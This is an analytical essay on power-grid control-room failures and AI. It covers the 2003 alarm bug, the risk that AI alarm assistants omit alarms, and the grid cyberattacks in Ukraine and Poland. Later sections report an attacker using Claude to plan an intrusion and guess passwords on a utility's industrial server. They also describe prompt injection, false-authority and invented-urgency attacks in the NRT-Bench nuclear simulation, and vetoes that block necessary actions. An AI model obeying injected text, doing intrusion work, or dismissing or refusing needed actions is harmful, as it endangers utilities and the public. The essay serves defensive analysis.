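FirstEnergy's EMS was a GE product called XA/21, in service since 1995. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* recounts how GE traced the fault to a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches the same data first. Suppose two processes each add an entry to a list of seven. If both read the length before either writes, both write to position eight and one entry is lost. Programmers normally prevent this by letting only one process write at a time, but a coding error in the XA/21 let two processes write to the same data structure at once. The corrupted data sent the alarm process into an endless loop.

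The two processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds. GE's engineers, working with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, needed about eight weeks to find the fault in about a million lines of code. To reproduce it, they had to add delays to the program while feeding it alarms. GE then sent more than 100 utilities a patch and a tool to repair corrupted alarm logs.

GE manager Mike Unum doubted that more testing would have found the fault, because the XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system runs n hours without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n, here one failure per million hours. A hundred control rooms using the XA/21 would together run it for 876,000 hours a year, so the record is compatible with nearly one such failure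 a year among them.

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, took a harder line than Unum in the same article. He argued that makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on building robust software. He may well be right, but a utility cannot wait for fault-free software, so it needs a way to notice failures whose causes nobody has yet imagined.

In Unum's account, an unusual combination of events and alarm conditions triggered the fault. Such combinations are more likely when a grid is in trouble, so the timing was not pure bad luck. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a similar case from 2022, in which a flaw in antivirus software locked up a utility's EMS servers. The flaw did not appear on the test servers because they handled far less file traffic than the live ones. Software of this kind is most likely to fail when the operators are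 busiest, so its average reliability over a year overstates its reliability at those times.

### What a test alarm would have shown

The task force noted that an alarm system can also signal its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's had no such function. NERC's standards now require a monitor on the alarm processor. A simple monitor sends a test alarm at fixed intervals through the whole chain, from the incoming data to the operator's screen, and a separate timer sounds if the test alarm does not arrive.

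If FirstEnergy had sent a test alarm every five minutes and allowed one minute for it to arrive, a timer could have alerted operators to the stall. In the worst case, a test would have got through at 14:14, just before the stall. The next would have gone out at 14:19, and the timer would have sounded at 14:20. That would have warned the operators that they were working without alarms about 45 minutes before the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05. A more cautious design that waited for two missing tests would have sounded at 14:25, 40 minutes before the line tripped.

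If a test runs every T minutes and the timer sounds after m missing tests plus a wait of w minutes, the longest delay between a failure and the timer sounding is mT + w minutes. With one missing test enough to trigger the timer, a half-hourly test would have revealed the failure by 14:45, 20 minutes before the first line loss. An hourly test might not have revealed it until 15:15, ten minutes after that loss. The exact minute of the stall is unknown, so both detection times could be slightly later.

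Both five-minute designs would have raised an alarm before the Star-South Canton line tripped briefly at 14:27. When AEP called about the trip at 14:32, FirstEnergy's operators would have known that the lack of alarms on their own screen was not evidence that the grid was fine. The test sent at 15:09 would also have failed to arrive, so the IT staff would have learned at 15:10 that the restart had not worked, instead of at 15:42, after the third line had gone out.

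The test has to exercise the function itself. After a more recent failure involving two control centres, PJM (2025) advised utilities to enforce robust heartbeats, which are regular signals from one computer to another that show it is still running. Heartbeats can detect a server that has stopped, but they would probably have missed the failure of FirstEnergy's alarm process after 15:08, when the server and the process were both still running.

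Even without a test alarm, an unusual silence can suggest that alarm software has failed. Tom Kropp of EPRI said after the blackout that a system behaving abnormally well deserves suspicion. If a control room receives 12 alarms an hour on average, at random times, the chance of hearing none for half an hour is e<sup>−6</sup>, or about 1 in 400. A program that only counted alarms could have flagged FirstEnergy's silence before 15:00, and so could an AI agent with access to the count.

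### When there are too many alarms

Kroposki's figure of 1,000 alarms an hour leaves 3.6 seconds for each one. That is too little time to read an alarm, find the equipment on a diagram and decide whether the alarm matters, so operators have to skip most alarms when they arrive at that rate.

MISO came close to this the same afternoon, when it had a list of several hundred contingency violations. Its operators discussed the violations on FirstEnergy's system with PJM, but the task force found no indication that they dealt with them. If the list had 300 entries and each took 20 seconds to assess, one person would have needed 100 minutes to assess them all, well over the hour that passed between FirstEnergy's first line loss and the cascade.

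Software that groups and ranks alarms would help with a list like this, and vendors and laboratories now offer AI for this task. Such software would not have helped FirstEnergy, because the company's alarm system was producing no alarms to group or rank.

### How often control rooms lose these functions now

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 events in 2024 in which a control room lost EMS functions, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend over five years is downward. In 27 of the 42, the utility completely lost the ability to monitor or control its part of the grid. Losses of state estimation or contingency analysis rose from six to ten, mainly because of errors in utilities' models of their neighbours' systems. None of the 42 events led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply.

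From 2020 to 2024, the average energy management system (EMS) outage lasted 77 minutes, and software was the largest contributor. NERC puts EMS availability at 99.992 percent, or about 42 minutes of lost function per system each year. That is a good record, but FirstEnergy lost its first line only 51 minutes after its last valid alarm, so an outage of average length can last long enough for operators to miss a line loss.

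Those figures cover only failures that someone found and reported. They probably miss most of the hours in which an EMS ran normally but showed false information. NERC's guide describes a 2022 case in which a utility loaded a new network model and its state estimator kept solving with power readings that had stopped updating. In 2023, a mistake in translating another utility's model caused its automatic generation control to send invalid instructions to power plants. The utility discovered this from an abnormal imbalance between generation and demand. Failures during switchovers also still occur. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026), a notice from June, announces a new lesson on a "SCADA Failover Event".

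### How an AI alarm assistant could fail in the same way

An AI alarm assistant summarizes alarms for the operator, which means leaving some out. If the summary mentions four alarms out of 200, the operator cannot tell from it whether the other 196 were trivial. An invented alarm is less dangerous in this respect, because the operator can check the equipment and find nothing wrong.

Some designs try to limit the harm a language model can do by keeping it from handling the measurements. In *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System* (2026), the model only translates an operator's question into a database query, and fixed checks then calculate whether a voltage or power flow has broken its limits. This should prevent invented readings, but the system could still fail silently. If the model picks the wrong substation or hour, the query may run without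 error and return no rows, and an operator could easily take an empty table to mean there are no violations.

Stale data are harder to spot in prose than on a chart. Anyone who looked at FirstEnergy's charts could see the flat lines. An assistant reading the 2022 state estimator's output would have received a complete solution, presumably with a fresh time stamp, because the calculation was new even though the readings were old. To notice the problem, it would have had to check the age of each measurement, and that check depends on accurate clocks. NERC reports that one utility lost all monitoring and control after it replaced a failed GPS clock and set up the time signal incorrectly.

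A restart could be more misleading with a language model than it was in 2003. Suppose the IT staff restart an assistant but its connection to the alarm feed does not come back. A routine health check sends the model a question, gets a sensible reply and passes. When an operator asks what is happening on the grid, the model may answer that there are no significant alarms, which is true of the empty feed. FirstEnergy's stalled process produced no output, which is at least slightly suspicious, whereas a fluent all-clear every few minutes is reassuring.

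Test alarms would catch this, but they are harder to use with a language model than with ordinary alarm software. A fixed program treats a test alarm like any other, whereas a model can read the test label and may handle the alarm differently. The test therefore has to look like a real alarm, and the utility needs a reliable way to stop operators from acting on it. The model may also report one alarm and omit a similar one an hour later, so one successful test is little evidence that it will report the next alarm. By the same rule of thumb as before, about 300 successes without a miss would put the omission rate below 1 percent. Testing every five minutes would supply 288 results a day, but results from a calm day would reveal little about how the model performs during a storm.

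FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the stalled process, and a backup assistant that takes over the first one's notes and conversation may likewise inherit its mistake. If both run on the same model, they may overlook the same things even when the backup starts afresh. Some evidence for this comes from computer security, where companies use language models to decide which alerts about possible attacks to investigate.

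*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five ways of using a language model to investigate 1,247 security alerts, all with GPT-4.1. The published rates imply that about 225 of the alerts were real attacks, and all five approaches missed the same 26. If each had independently missed half of the attacks, all five would have missed about 225 × 0.5<sup>5</sup> = 7 in common. The shared model is one possible explanation for the overlap, and another is that some attacks are harder to see in the evidence. A sixth approach, which used the same model but a stricter procedure for investigating each alert, caught 23 of the 26. A backup that works differently therefore seems more useful than a second copy, even if both use the same model.

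### What the accuracy figures measure

There seems to be no published figure for how often grid alarm assistants omit an important alarm. EPRI's aLLarMa and NLR's SEA-IT have been demonstrated, but demonstrations don't measure omissions. The closest comparison with figures is security alerts, where there are also a few real events among many false alarms and a dismissed alert disappears from view.

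Overall accuracy in such studies can hide missed attacks, the error that matters most here. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on two sets of alerts. In one set, which had 30 false alarms and five real attacks, GPT-5 dismissed all the false alarms but missed one attack. Its accuracy was therefore 97.1 percent (34 out of 35), even though it missed 20 percent of the attacks. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 85.7 percent (30 out of 35), and a program that dismissed every alert would have had the same score. Five attacks are too few for a firm estimate of the miss rate, and GPT-5 caught 96 percent of the attacks in the other set.

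Miss rates in larger tests vary widely. The best of the five approaches in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* missed 40.4 percent of attacks. The stricter procedure cut this to 3.1 percent, or about seven attacks, but required people to investigate 18.4 percent of all alerts. The remaining misses included all three alerts about network service scanning. Three cases prove little, but an assistant with a low average miss rate might still miss every alarm of one kind.

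*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a small commercial model wrongly closed 45.2 percent of the attack alerts in its simulated test data. An even smaller model wrongly closed 26.9 percent after training on labelled examples, and 15.6 percent after further training that rewarded correct verdicts. Those results are for types of attack that the smaller model had seen in training. On unfamiliar types, the reward training made its performance worse because it had become readier to close alerts in general. This is worrying for the grid because a utility's alarm history consists almost entirely of days without a blackout, so an assistant tuned on it would learn mostly from alarms that turned out not to matter.

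There is less evidence for physical equipment. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested an agent that raises alarms about the condition of industrial machines. Its alarms were meaningful 75 percent of the time, and in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals it raised one false alarm and one redundant one. The paper calls this false alarm rate significantly better than that of existing systems but warns that false alarms would increase over longer runs. At one false alarm per 20 tests, checking one healthy machine every five minutes would produce about 14 false alarms a day.

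Several of these models were small or already old when the tests appeared, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Nobody can convert these percentages into a rate for a control room, where alarms come from equipment that obeys physical laws and one fault often sets off dozens of related alarms. These differences might make the task easier than it is in computer security, but someone would have to measure that.

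### Beside the raw alarms or in place of them

Whether an imperfect assistant helps depends on what it replaces. Suppose that during a flood of alarms, an operator working from the raw list overlooks an important alarm 30 percent of the time, and an assistant's summary omits it 20 percent of the time. Replacing the list with the summary reduces misses to 20 percent. Keeping both reduces them to 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent, if the operator uses both and the errors are independent.

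On a quiet day, an operator without help might overlook only 1 percent of important alarms. Even if the assistant's own miss rate fell to 5 percent, replacing the raw alarms with its summary would make misses five times as common. So replacing the raw alarms can make sense during a flood of alarms and still be a bad permanent policy. The 6 percent miss rate also depends on operators reading both the list and the summary. Operators who come to rely on the summary may stop reading the list, and the rate then drifts back towards the assistant's own 20 percent.

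A utility can also limit which alerts the assistant may close. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a rule outside the model allowed it to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that the model had wrongly closed and added only 4.6 false alarms a day, but the other 17 stayed closed.

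None of this would have helped FirstEnergy if the assistant had read only the output of the alarm process, because after 14:14 both the raw list and the summary would have been empty. An assistant that read the SCADA measurements directly could have noticed the first lost line and, more usefully, that no alarm had reported it.

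## Attackers who work through the operators' own controls

FirstEnergy's control system failed by accident, but in Ukraine in 2015, intruders logged in to the control systems of three electricity companies and switched off substations while the staff watched. The breakers worked as designed, opening on commands from a logged-in user, and the system could not detect that the user was an intruder. An AI agent with permission to issue commands would be another logged-in user, and attackers now have AI systems too.

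### Loss of view and loss of control

Several different things can go wrong when someone breaks into a control system. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, separates them roughly as follows:

- Loss of view means that operators cannot see the state of the equipment until someone restarts it or goes to the site.
- Denial of control means that operators temporarily cannot command the equipment. If they still cannot do so after the interference has ended, MITRE calls it loss of control.
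- Manipulation of control means that the attacker commands the equipment.
- Manipulation of view means that the attacker shows operators false readings, a separate problem that played no reported part in the attacks described here.

Attackers have to manipulate the controls to switch anything off directly. SANS, a security training institute that studied the 2015 attack, pointed out that a local grid without its SCADA system keeps supplying power until something changes the state of the equipment. Operators' loss of sight of the grid does more harm when something else goes wrong, as in Ohio in 2003, or when attackers blind them after causing a blackout.

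| Attack | Manipulation of control | Denial or loss of control | Loss of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Intruders opened breakers from the operators' screens | Intruders locked staff out and disabled links to substations | Intruders wiped workstations and servers |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Software sent the breaker commands | Software could block some communication channels | Software wiped control computers |
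| Ukraine, 2022 | Intruders sent commands through the utility's control software | None reported | None reported |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | None reported | Grid operators lost remote control | Grid operators lost contact with the sites |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Intruders stopped the turbine's controllers | New passwords locked staff out of the controllers | Network devices became unreachable |

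### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

The most detailed public analysis is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier through emails with infected attachments. They stole staff passwords and used them to reach the control networks, where remote log-in apparently required no second proof of identity. The three companies used different control software, so the attackers had to learn how to operate each system.

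On the afternoon of 23 December, the attackers struck all three companies within half an hour. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes staff watching the cursors move across their screens as substations shut down. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the staff could not log back in. About 225,000 customers lost power. The published total of 27 substations is almost certainly too low, since Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, reported 30 by itself.

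The rest of the attack was meant to slow the recovery. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, reports that the attackers wiped computers and disabled the devices that passed commands to substation equipment. They also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Sobczak and Behr report that one control centre lost its backup power at 18:00 and could not restart its systems.

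Thousands of calls also flooded at least one company's telephone lines. E-ISAC thinks the calls were meant mainly to frustrate customers who wanted to report the outage or ask about it. But CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, found that the calls, together with a power cut to the telephone exchange, made it much harder for responders to communicate.

The attackers caused the blackout by opening the breakers themselves, using the ordinary controls. Early reports blamed malware, but E-ISAC concluded that none of the malicious programs contained what was needed to cause the blackout. A security tool that scanned only for malware could therefore have removed every infected file it found and still missed the commands that cut the power.

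CISA's team could not independently examine the technical records, and E-ISAC had malware samples and some logs but no recordings of network traffic during the attack. The accounts still agree on how the breakers opened, and staff at several companies saw it happen.

E-ISAC judged that the attack had little effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole. Field crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, but the worst-hit companies operated manually for months because they could not trust their networks.

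### Ukraine in 2016 and 2022

On 17 December 2016, a program known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE sent breaker commands at a transmission substation near Kyiv, so attackers no longer had to operate the control screens themselves, as they had a year earlier. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware to affect a power grid directly, acting "semi-autonomously". The city lost about a fifth of its power capacity for around an hour, according to a *Wired* report quoted by OODA Loop.

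The program's commands were valid messages in the language that substations use. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez et al., 2026) explains that monitoring tools that could not interpret this language could not distinguish the program's commands from authorised ones. The program was a step towards automated attack, but it carried out functions that its developers had written beforehand. An AI agent could work out new steps when it encountered equipment that its user had not expected.

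The 2016 attackers also tried and failed to disable protective relays. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues think the aim was to hinder restoration. Dragos, an industrial control system security company, sees the blackout as a first step towards an attack on the protection itself. In 2015, crews had restored power by closing the breakers by hand. If they had done the same in 2016 while the relays were out of action, a short circuit might have damaged equipment before anything disconnected it.

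In the next confirmed case, the attackers used less specialized software. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, a report for the security company Mandiant, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) write that intruders may have had access to a Ukrainian utility's SCADA system for up to three months. On 10 October 2022, the intruders used a program that came with the system to send commands, probably to open breakers. The resulting outage coincided with missile strikes on infrastructure across the country. Proska and colleagues do not say how many customers lost power or for how long.

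The SCADA software was a version that its maker no longer supported, and it left open a command interface that newer versions had disabled by default since 2014. Two days after the outage, the attackers wiped computers in the utility's office network but not the control system, possibly because different teams had failed to coordinate.

Proska and colleagues estimate that the attackers may have developed the control-system part of the attack in as little as two months. They attribute the speed partly to the attackers' use of tools already on the utility's machines. So the skill and time needed for such an attack were already falling before AI models could have given much help.

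### Poland, 29 December 2025

The Polish attacks affected far more sites, but no customers lost power. During cold, snowy weather, intruders struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power plant that heats nearly half a million customers' homes. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the first account from Poland's national computer emergency team, calls the attacks purely destructive.

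At the farms, the attackers damaged the devices that connected each site to the grid operator's SCADA system. The operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. In two cases the attackers also disabled relays, which the 2016 attackers had tried and failed to do. They also had enough access to interrupt generation, but CERT Polska assessed that losing the output of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

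The large plant's security software detected changes to decoy files that no legitimate program should have touched, and stopped the destruction of data on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again later that day with a modified version of the malware, which also failed. There had been signs of an intrusion since March.

According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska found no effect on grid stability. Both could be right if the minister meant local supply from the large plant, since a city can lose power or heat while the national grid stays stable.

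In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reported another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped there at about 07:00 on 29 December because intruders had halted the industrial controllers that ran them. The intruders had also set a password to keep the staff out.

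Starting at about 07:30, the operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The attackers were still in the network and remained there until about 10:10. No customers lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder but was probably justified to get the plant running again.

Nobody at the plant realised this was an attack. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because of the other attacks that day and needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

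Weak access controls recur throughout the Polish accounts. Remote log-in at the farms did not require a second proof of identity, and many devices still had default passwords. At the smaller plant, the attackers reached a controller that still had its factory password, connecting from a wind farm over a private mobile network that both sites used.

### The agent as one more operator console

In the 2015 attack, the attackers needed only a valid session on an operator's workstation to open breakers. Anyone who controls a trusted session can issue the commands it allows. An AI agent with command rights needs such a session too, so the utility has one more to protect.

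The agent needs an account to send commands to SCADA. An intruder who steals that account's password or digital key can send commands directly, bypassing the language model and any protection its training, caution or instructions would provide. Utilities may also find this account harder to protect than a person's. A program cannot enter a code from a phone, and because the agent works around the clock, activity at three in the morning would not look suspicious as it would for a day-shift dispatcher.

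An intruder could also log in as an operator and give the agent instructions. The attackers of 2015 had to learn three control systems before they could use them. An agent that turns "disconnect the eastern district" into the right sequence of breaker commands would do part of that work for an intruder who didn't know which breakers supplied the district. (Attackers might also influence an agent through text that it reads, without logging in to anything, but that is a different weakness.)

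An ordinary console carries out any valid command, but an agent might refuse an order to black out a district or ask the control room to confirm it. Either response could stop a careless intruder. But the agent could not refuse every such order, because operators sometimes have to disconnect customers to save the grid, as RC West did during the 2026 wildfires. An intruder with months of access could read past emergency orders and write a convincing one.

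The damage an intruder can do with a stolen session depends on how much of the grid that session controls. Suppose a utility has four consoles, each able to operate a quarter of its breakers, and each has the same small chance p of being compromised in a year. The expected share of breakers exposed is 4 × p × 0.25 = p. If the utility adds an agent with the same chance of compromise and authority over every breaker, the expected share doubles to p + p × 1 = 2p. An agent limited to a quarter of the breakers would raise it from p to only 1.25p.

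Limits of this kind already exist for human operators, and E-ISAC suggested them after the Ukrainian attack. There will be pressure to exempt an AI agent from them, since much of its appeal is that it can look at the whole grid at once. But it can do that with read access to the whole grid and permission to operate only a very small part of it.

A trusted agent could also delay the discovery of an attack. In Ukraine, a cursor moving by itself was an obvious sign that something was wrong. At the Polish plant, however, the staff accepted an innocent explanation because contractors were working there. In a control room where an agent routinely operates breakers, switching that no person has ordered would be normal. Operators who see a breaker open unexpectedly may look for the agent's reason before they consider whether someone else opened it.

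Operators could answer that question quickly from a reliable record of the agent's commands, provided the intruder could not change the record. The attackers in Ukraine deleted some logs, and those in Poland destroyed or reset devices that held logs. If the record were kept on the same servers as the agent, an attack on those servers might destroy it too.

An agent might also help the defenders. The intruders were in the Ukrainian networks for more than six months, and the first traces at the large Polish plant appeared nine months before the attempted destruction. An AI system that read log-in records every day could plausibly have noticed some of this activity, although nobody has shown that it would have in these cases. It would need access to the records but no control over any breakers.

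### Restoring power by hand

The 2015 blackout was short because the companies could work without the systems the attackers had taken over. Their crews could reach the substations and knew how to operate the equipment, and the breakers were undamaged. SANS praised the restoration but warned that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way.

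How quickly power is restored depends as much on the number of people as on their skill. Kyivoblenergo's outage began at about 15:35, and its last customers had power again at 18:56, about 200 minutes later. Suppose a crew needs 40 minutes on average to reach a substation, check it and close its breakers. Six crews could restore 30 substations in 200 minutes, while three crews would need almost seven hours. The company's real staffing may have been quite different, but halving the number of crews would still roughly double the time.

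An AI agent would not directly replace those field crews, but a utility that uses one might decide it needs fewer dispatchers. After an attack, dispatchers have to direct the crews, keep track of which breakers are open and decide what to reconnect first. If they normally ask the agent for the switching sequence, they may not have worked one out themselves for years. I know of no measurements of how fast such skills fade among grid operators.

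The agent would probably be unavailable when the staff needed it most. The Ukrainian attackers wiped servers and workstations and cut backup power, so an agent running on those machines would have stopped working. Even if it kept running, the staff would have to decide whether to trust it. The Ukrainian companies did not trust their own networks for months, so the dispatchers would have had to work without the agent for that long.

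Recovery at the smaller Polish plant was easier because the operators had clean copies of the controllers' programs. A utility could likewise keep a clean copy of an agent's model, instructions and tool settings. The notes the agent had made while working would be harder to deal with. An intruder might have altered them, but deleting them would remove whatever the agent had learned about the current state of the grid.

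An AI assistant with no connection to the control system could make manual restoration faster. It might run on a laptop with up-to-date network diagrams and help dispatchers prepare switching sequences for the crews. Like the dispatchers, it would have to rely on what the crews reported by telephone or radio. Its usefulness would depend on staff being able to spot a wrong sequence, which again requires people who can do the job without it.

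### Whether AI will make such attacks more common

The argument that AI will lead to more attacks on power grids has three premises: most attackers used to be kept out by their lack of knowledge about control systems, AI now supplies that knowledge, and the other barriers are too weak to compensate.

The Ukrainian cases support the first premise only in part. The 2015 attackers did need to understand the companies' control systems, but E-ISAC judged that their greatest strength was their ability to spend months on reconnaissance and then coordinate strikes on several sites, rather than their tools or expertise. By 2022, attackers could prepare the control-system part of an attack in perhaps two months by using the utility's own software.

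Few groups have had a motive, either. The US government attributes the 2015 attack to Russian state actors, Mandiant links the group behind the 2022 attack to Russian military intelligence, and The Record reports that the main Polish attacks were formally attributed in July 2026 to Russia's Federal Security Service. States like this could already hire specialists. AI may save them time, but it would make a bigger difference to criminals and other groups that never had specialists.

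The best evidence on the second premise comes from Monterrey, Mexico, where an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the operation and do most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data. Nothing suggested that the attacker knew much about industrial control systems or had set out to find one.

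While exploring the office network, Claude came across a server that connected the utility's business computers with its industrial systems. Although it had not been told about control systems, it recognised what the server was for and singled it out as a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated password-guessing attack, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the control system.

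In Monterrey, AI supplied the knowledge needed to recognise a control system and look for a way in. The case does not show whether Claude would have known what to do once inside. Dragos found no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment, but some tools took hours to develop instead of days or weeks. Dragos sells monitoring for control systems, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but it also played down fears of autonomous attacks on infrastructure.

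The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two simulated networks, one of which requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Its study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily each time a model's computing power for the attempt was multiplied, and the study found no plateau. An attacker with more money could therefore buy a better chance of success.

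Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the industrial attack in later tests, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Stronger models have appeared since, so three in ten is more likely to understate than overstate what is possible now.

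An attacker with a 30 percent success rate would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). But AISI points out that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert defenders, who could then block further attempts.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the defenders to expel the intruder with probability q. The chance that the intruder eventually succeeds is p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)). If p is 0.3 and the defenders detect nothing, the intruder will eventually succeed. If they catch half of the failures, the chance falls to 46 percent, and if they catch nine in ten, to 32 percent. Detection limits an AI attacker's ability to learn by trial and error, but it doesn't stop an attempt that works the first time.

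Companies that offer models as a service can watch for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that such models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyberattack skills. If that gap held, an open model would match the May result between September and December 2026. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

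The third premise is stronger than the argument needs. Attacks would become more common even without the other barriers collapsing, as long as those barriers improved more slowly than the attackers did. If AI doubled the number of attempts and tripled the share of intruders who could use the controls they reached, there would be six times as many harmful attacks, all else being equal. To offset that increase, utilities would have to cut the share of sites with weak access controls to a sixth of its current level.

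Monterrey and Poland show how much can depend on a single password. In Monterrey, the password guesses failed. At the smaller Polish plant, a controller still had its factory password, and the attackers went on to stop a turbine. There is no sign that they needed AI. Some of the Polish operator computers also survived because their passwords differed from the default.

The Polish attackers seem to have used AI once. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturer. The code was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only parts of each file, but it was much slower than overwriting the whole file would have been. One badly written function is weak evidence about what AI can do for attackers, particularly as models have improved since then.

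The attackers' automation at the wind and solar farms was also rigid. When it failed on one device, it did not continue to the others in that part of the network. An AI agent might have looked for the reason and continued. E-ISAC counted long reconnaissance as part of the 2015 attackers' greatest strength, and an AI agent could do such reconnaissance at many sites at once. This may help capable attackers more than any knowledge of control systems.

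Less capable attackers who get into control systems would still find it hard to cause a large blackout, because the grid can lose a good deal of equipment before customers notice. In Poland, customers would not have noticed even if all 30 sites had stopped generating. Small utilities have less backup. MITRE's catalogue entry *Loss of View* (2020, since updated) reports that in 2026 attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers at several US water utilities, which then could not monitor equipment such as water towers. If AI brings in more inexperienced attackers, local incidents like these are likely to increase well before regional blackouts do.

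## AI operators that are misled or misjudge their situation

Attackers can influence an AI agent without logging in to it, because the agent acts on what it reads. A few lines in an outage request or a supplier's notice might be enough. An agent can also do harm without an attacker if it is wrong about what it is connected to or what it is allowed to do.

### Hostile text, false authority and honest error

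In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. Phishing deceives people in a similar way, but in Ukraine in 2015 it got the intruders only as far as the office networks. If an agent has the authority to issue commands, a successful prompt injection could lead directly to a command.

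Someone may also contact the control room and pretend to be a manager or a regulator, or invent an emergency. When this happens by telephone, human operators can recognise a voice or call back on a known number. An agent that receives only text needs another way to verify the sender, such as a digital signature.

Honest errors can mislead operators even when there is no attacker. During the 2003 blackout a tree-trimming crew named the wrong line, and in 2011 Arizona Public Service wrongly assured its coordinator that a line would be back within minutes. Checking the sender's identity would not have helped, because both messages came from their real senders. Outdated documents can also mislead operators. In March 2026 Amazon reported that one recent outage of its shopping site involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki.

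Distrusting messages is also risky. FirstEnergy's operators received accurate warnings in 2003 and rejected them, so an AI agent that learns to resist false messages must still accept true ones.

### A simulated nuclear control room

The closest test of AI operators under attack is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which put a team of five AI operators in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant and sent the operators misleading messages. A senior operator had final authority, two others ran the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator could take only minor actions, and a safety adviser reviewed decisions. In each run, a single language model played all five roles.

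Messages arrived over four channels, each representing a different kind of attacker: an outsider, someone posing as management or maintenance staff, a compromised supplier, and a compromised AI assistant that the team might consult. The attacker could not operate the plant or write directly to the team's internal message system. The attacker could send up to ten messages per session and received a short summary of the effect after each one.

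The simulator tracked six critical safety functions, the basic conditions that keep a plant safe, and ended the run as soon as the team lost one. Harm was therefore measured by the state of the plant, so no other model had to judge whether a reply sounded dangerous.

For the main comparison, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions, word for word, to four models.

| Model | Sessions that ended in a lost safety function | When the attacker claimed false authority | When the attacker invented urgency |
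|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 (11.4%) | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 (11.4%) | 6.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 12.9% | 16.7% |

Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues call the models' weaknesses nearly disjoint, but the weaknesses need not be complementary to produce this result. If each model had failed independently at its own rate, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one, and the expected number that defeated all four would have been 0.02.

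Each model also faced each session only once, so we don't know whether a model that failed a session would fail it again. Some differences between models may still be real. Gemma lost a safety function in 7 of the 18 sessions designed to suppress a particular pressure alarm, and GPT-5.4-mini in only one, but this is the widest gap among many comparisons and could be due to chance.

A panel of all four models in which any member could veto an action would have blocked all 50 successful attacks. Lee and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a panel could achieve. Vetoes can also block necessary actions, such as emergency load shedding on a power grid. If each member independently refused 5 percent of necessary actions, the panel would refuse about 19 percent of them (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>).

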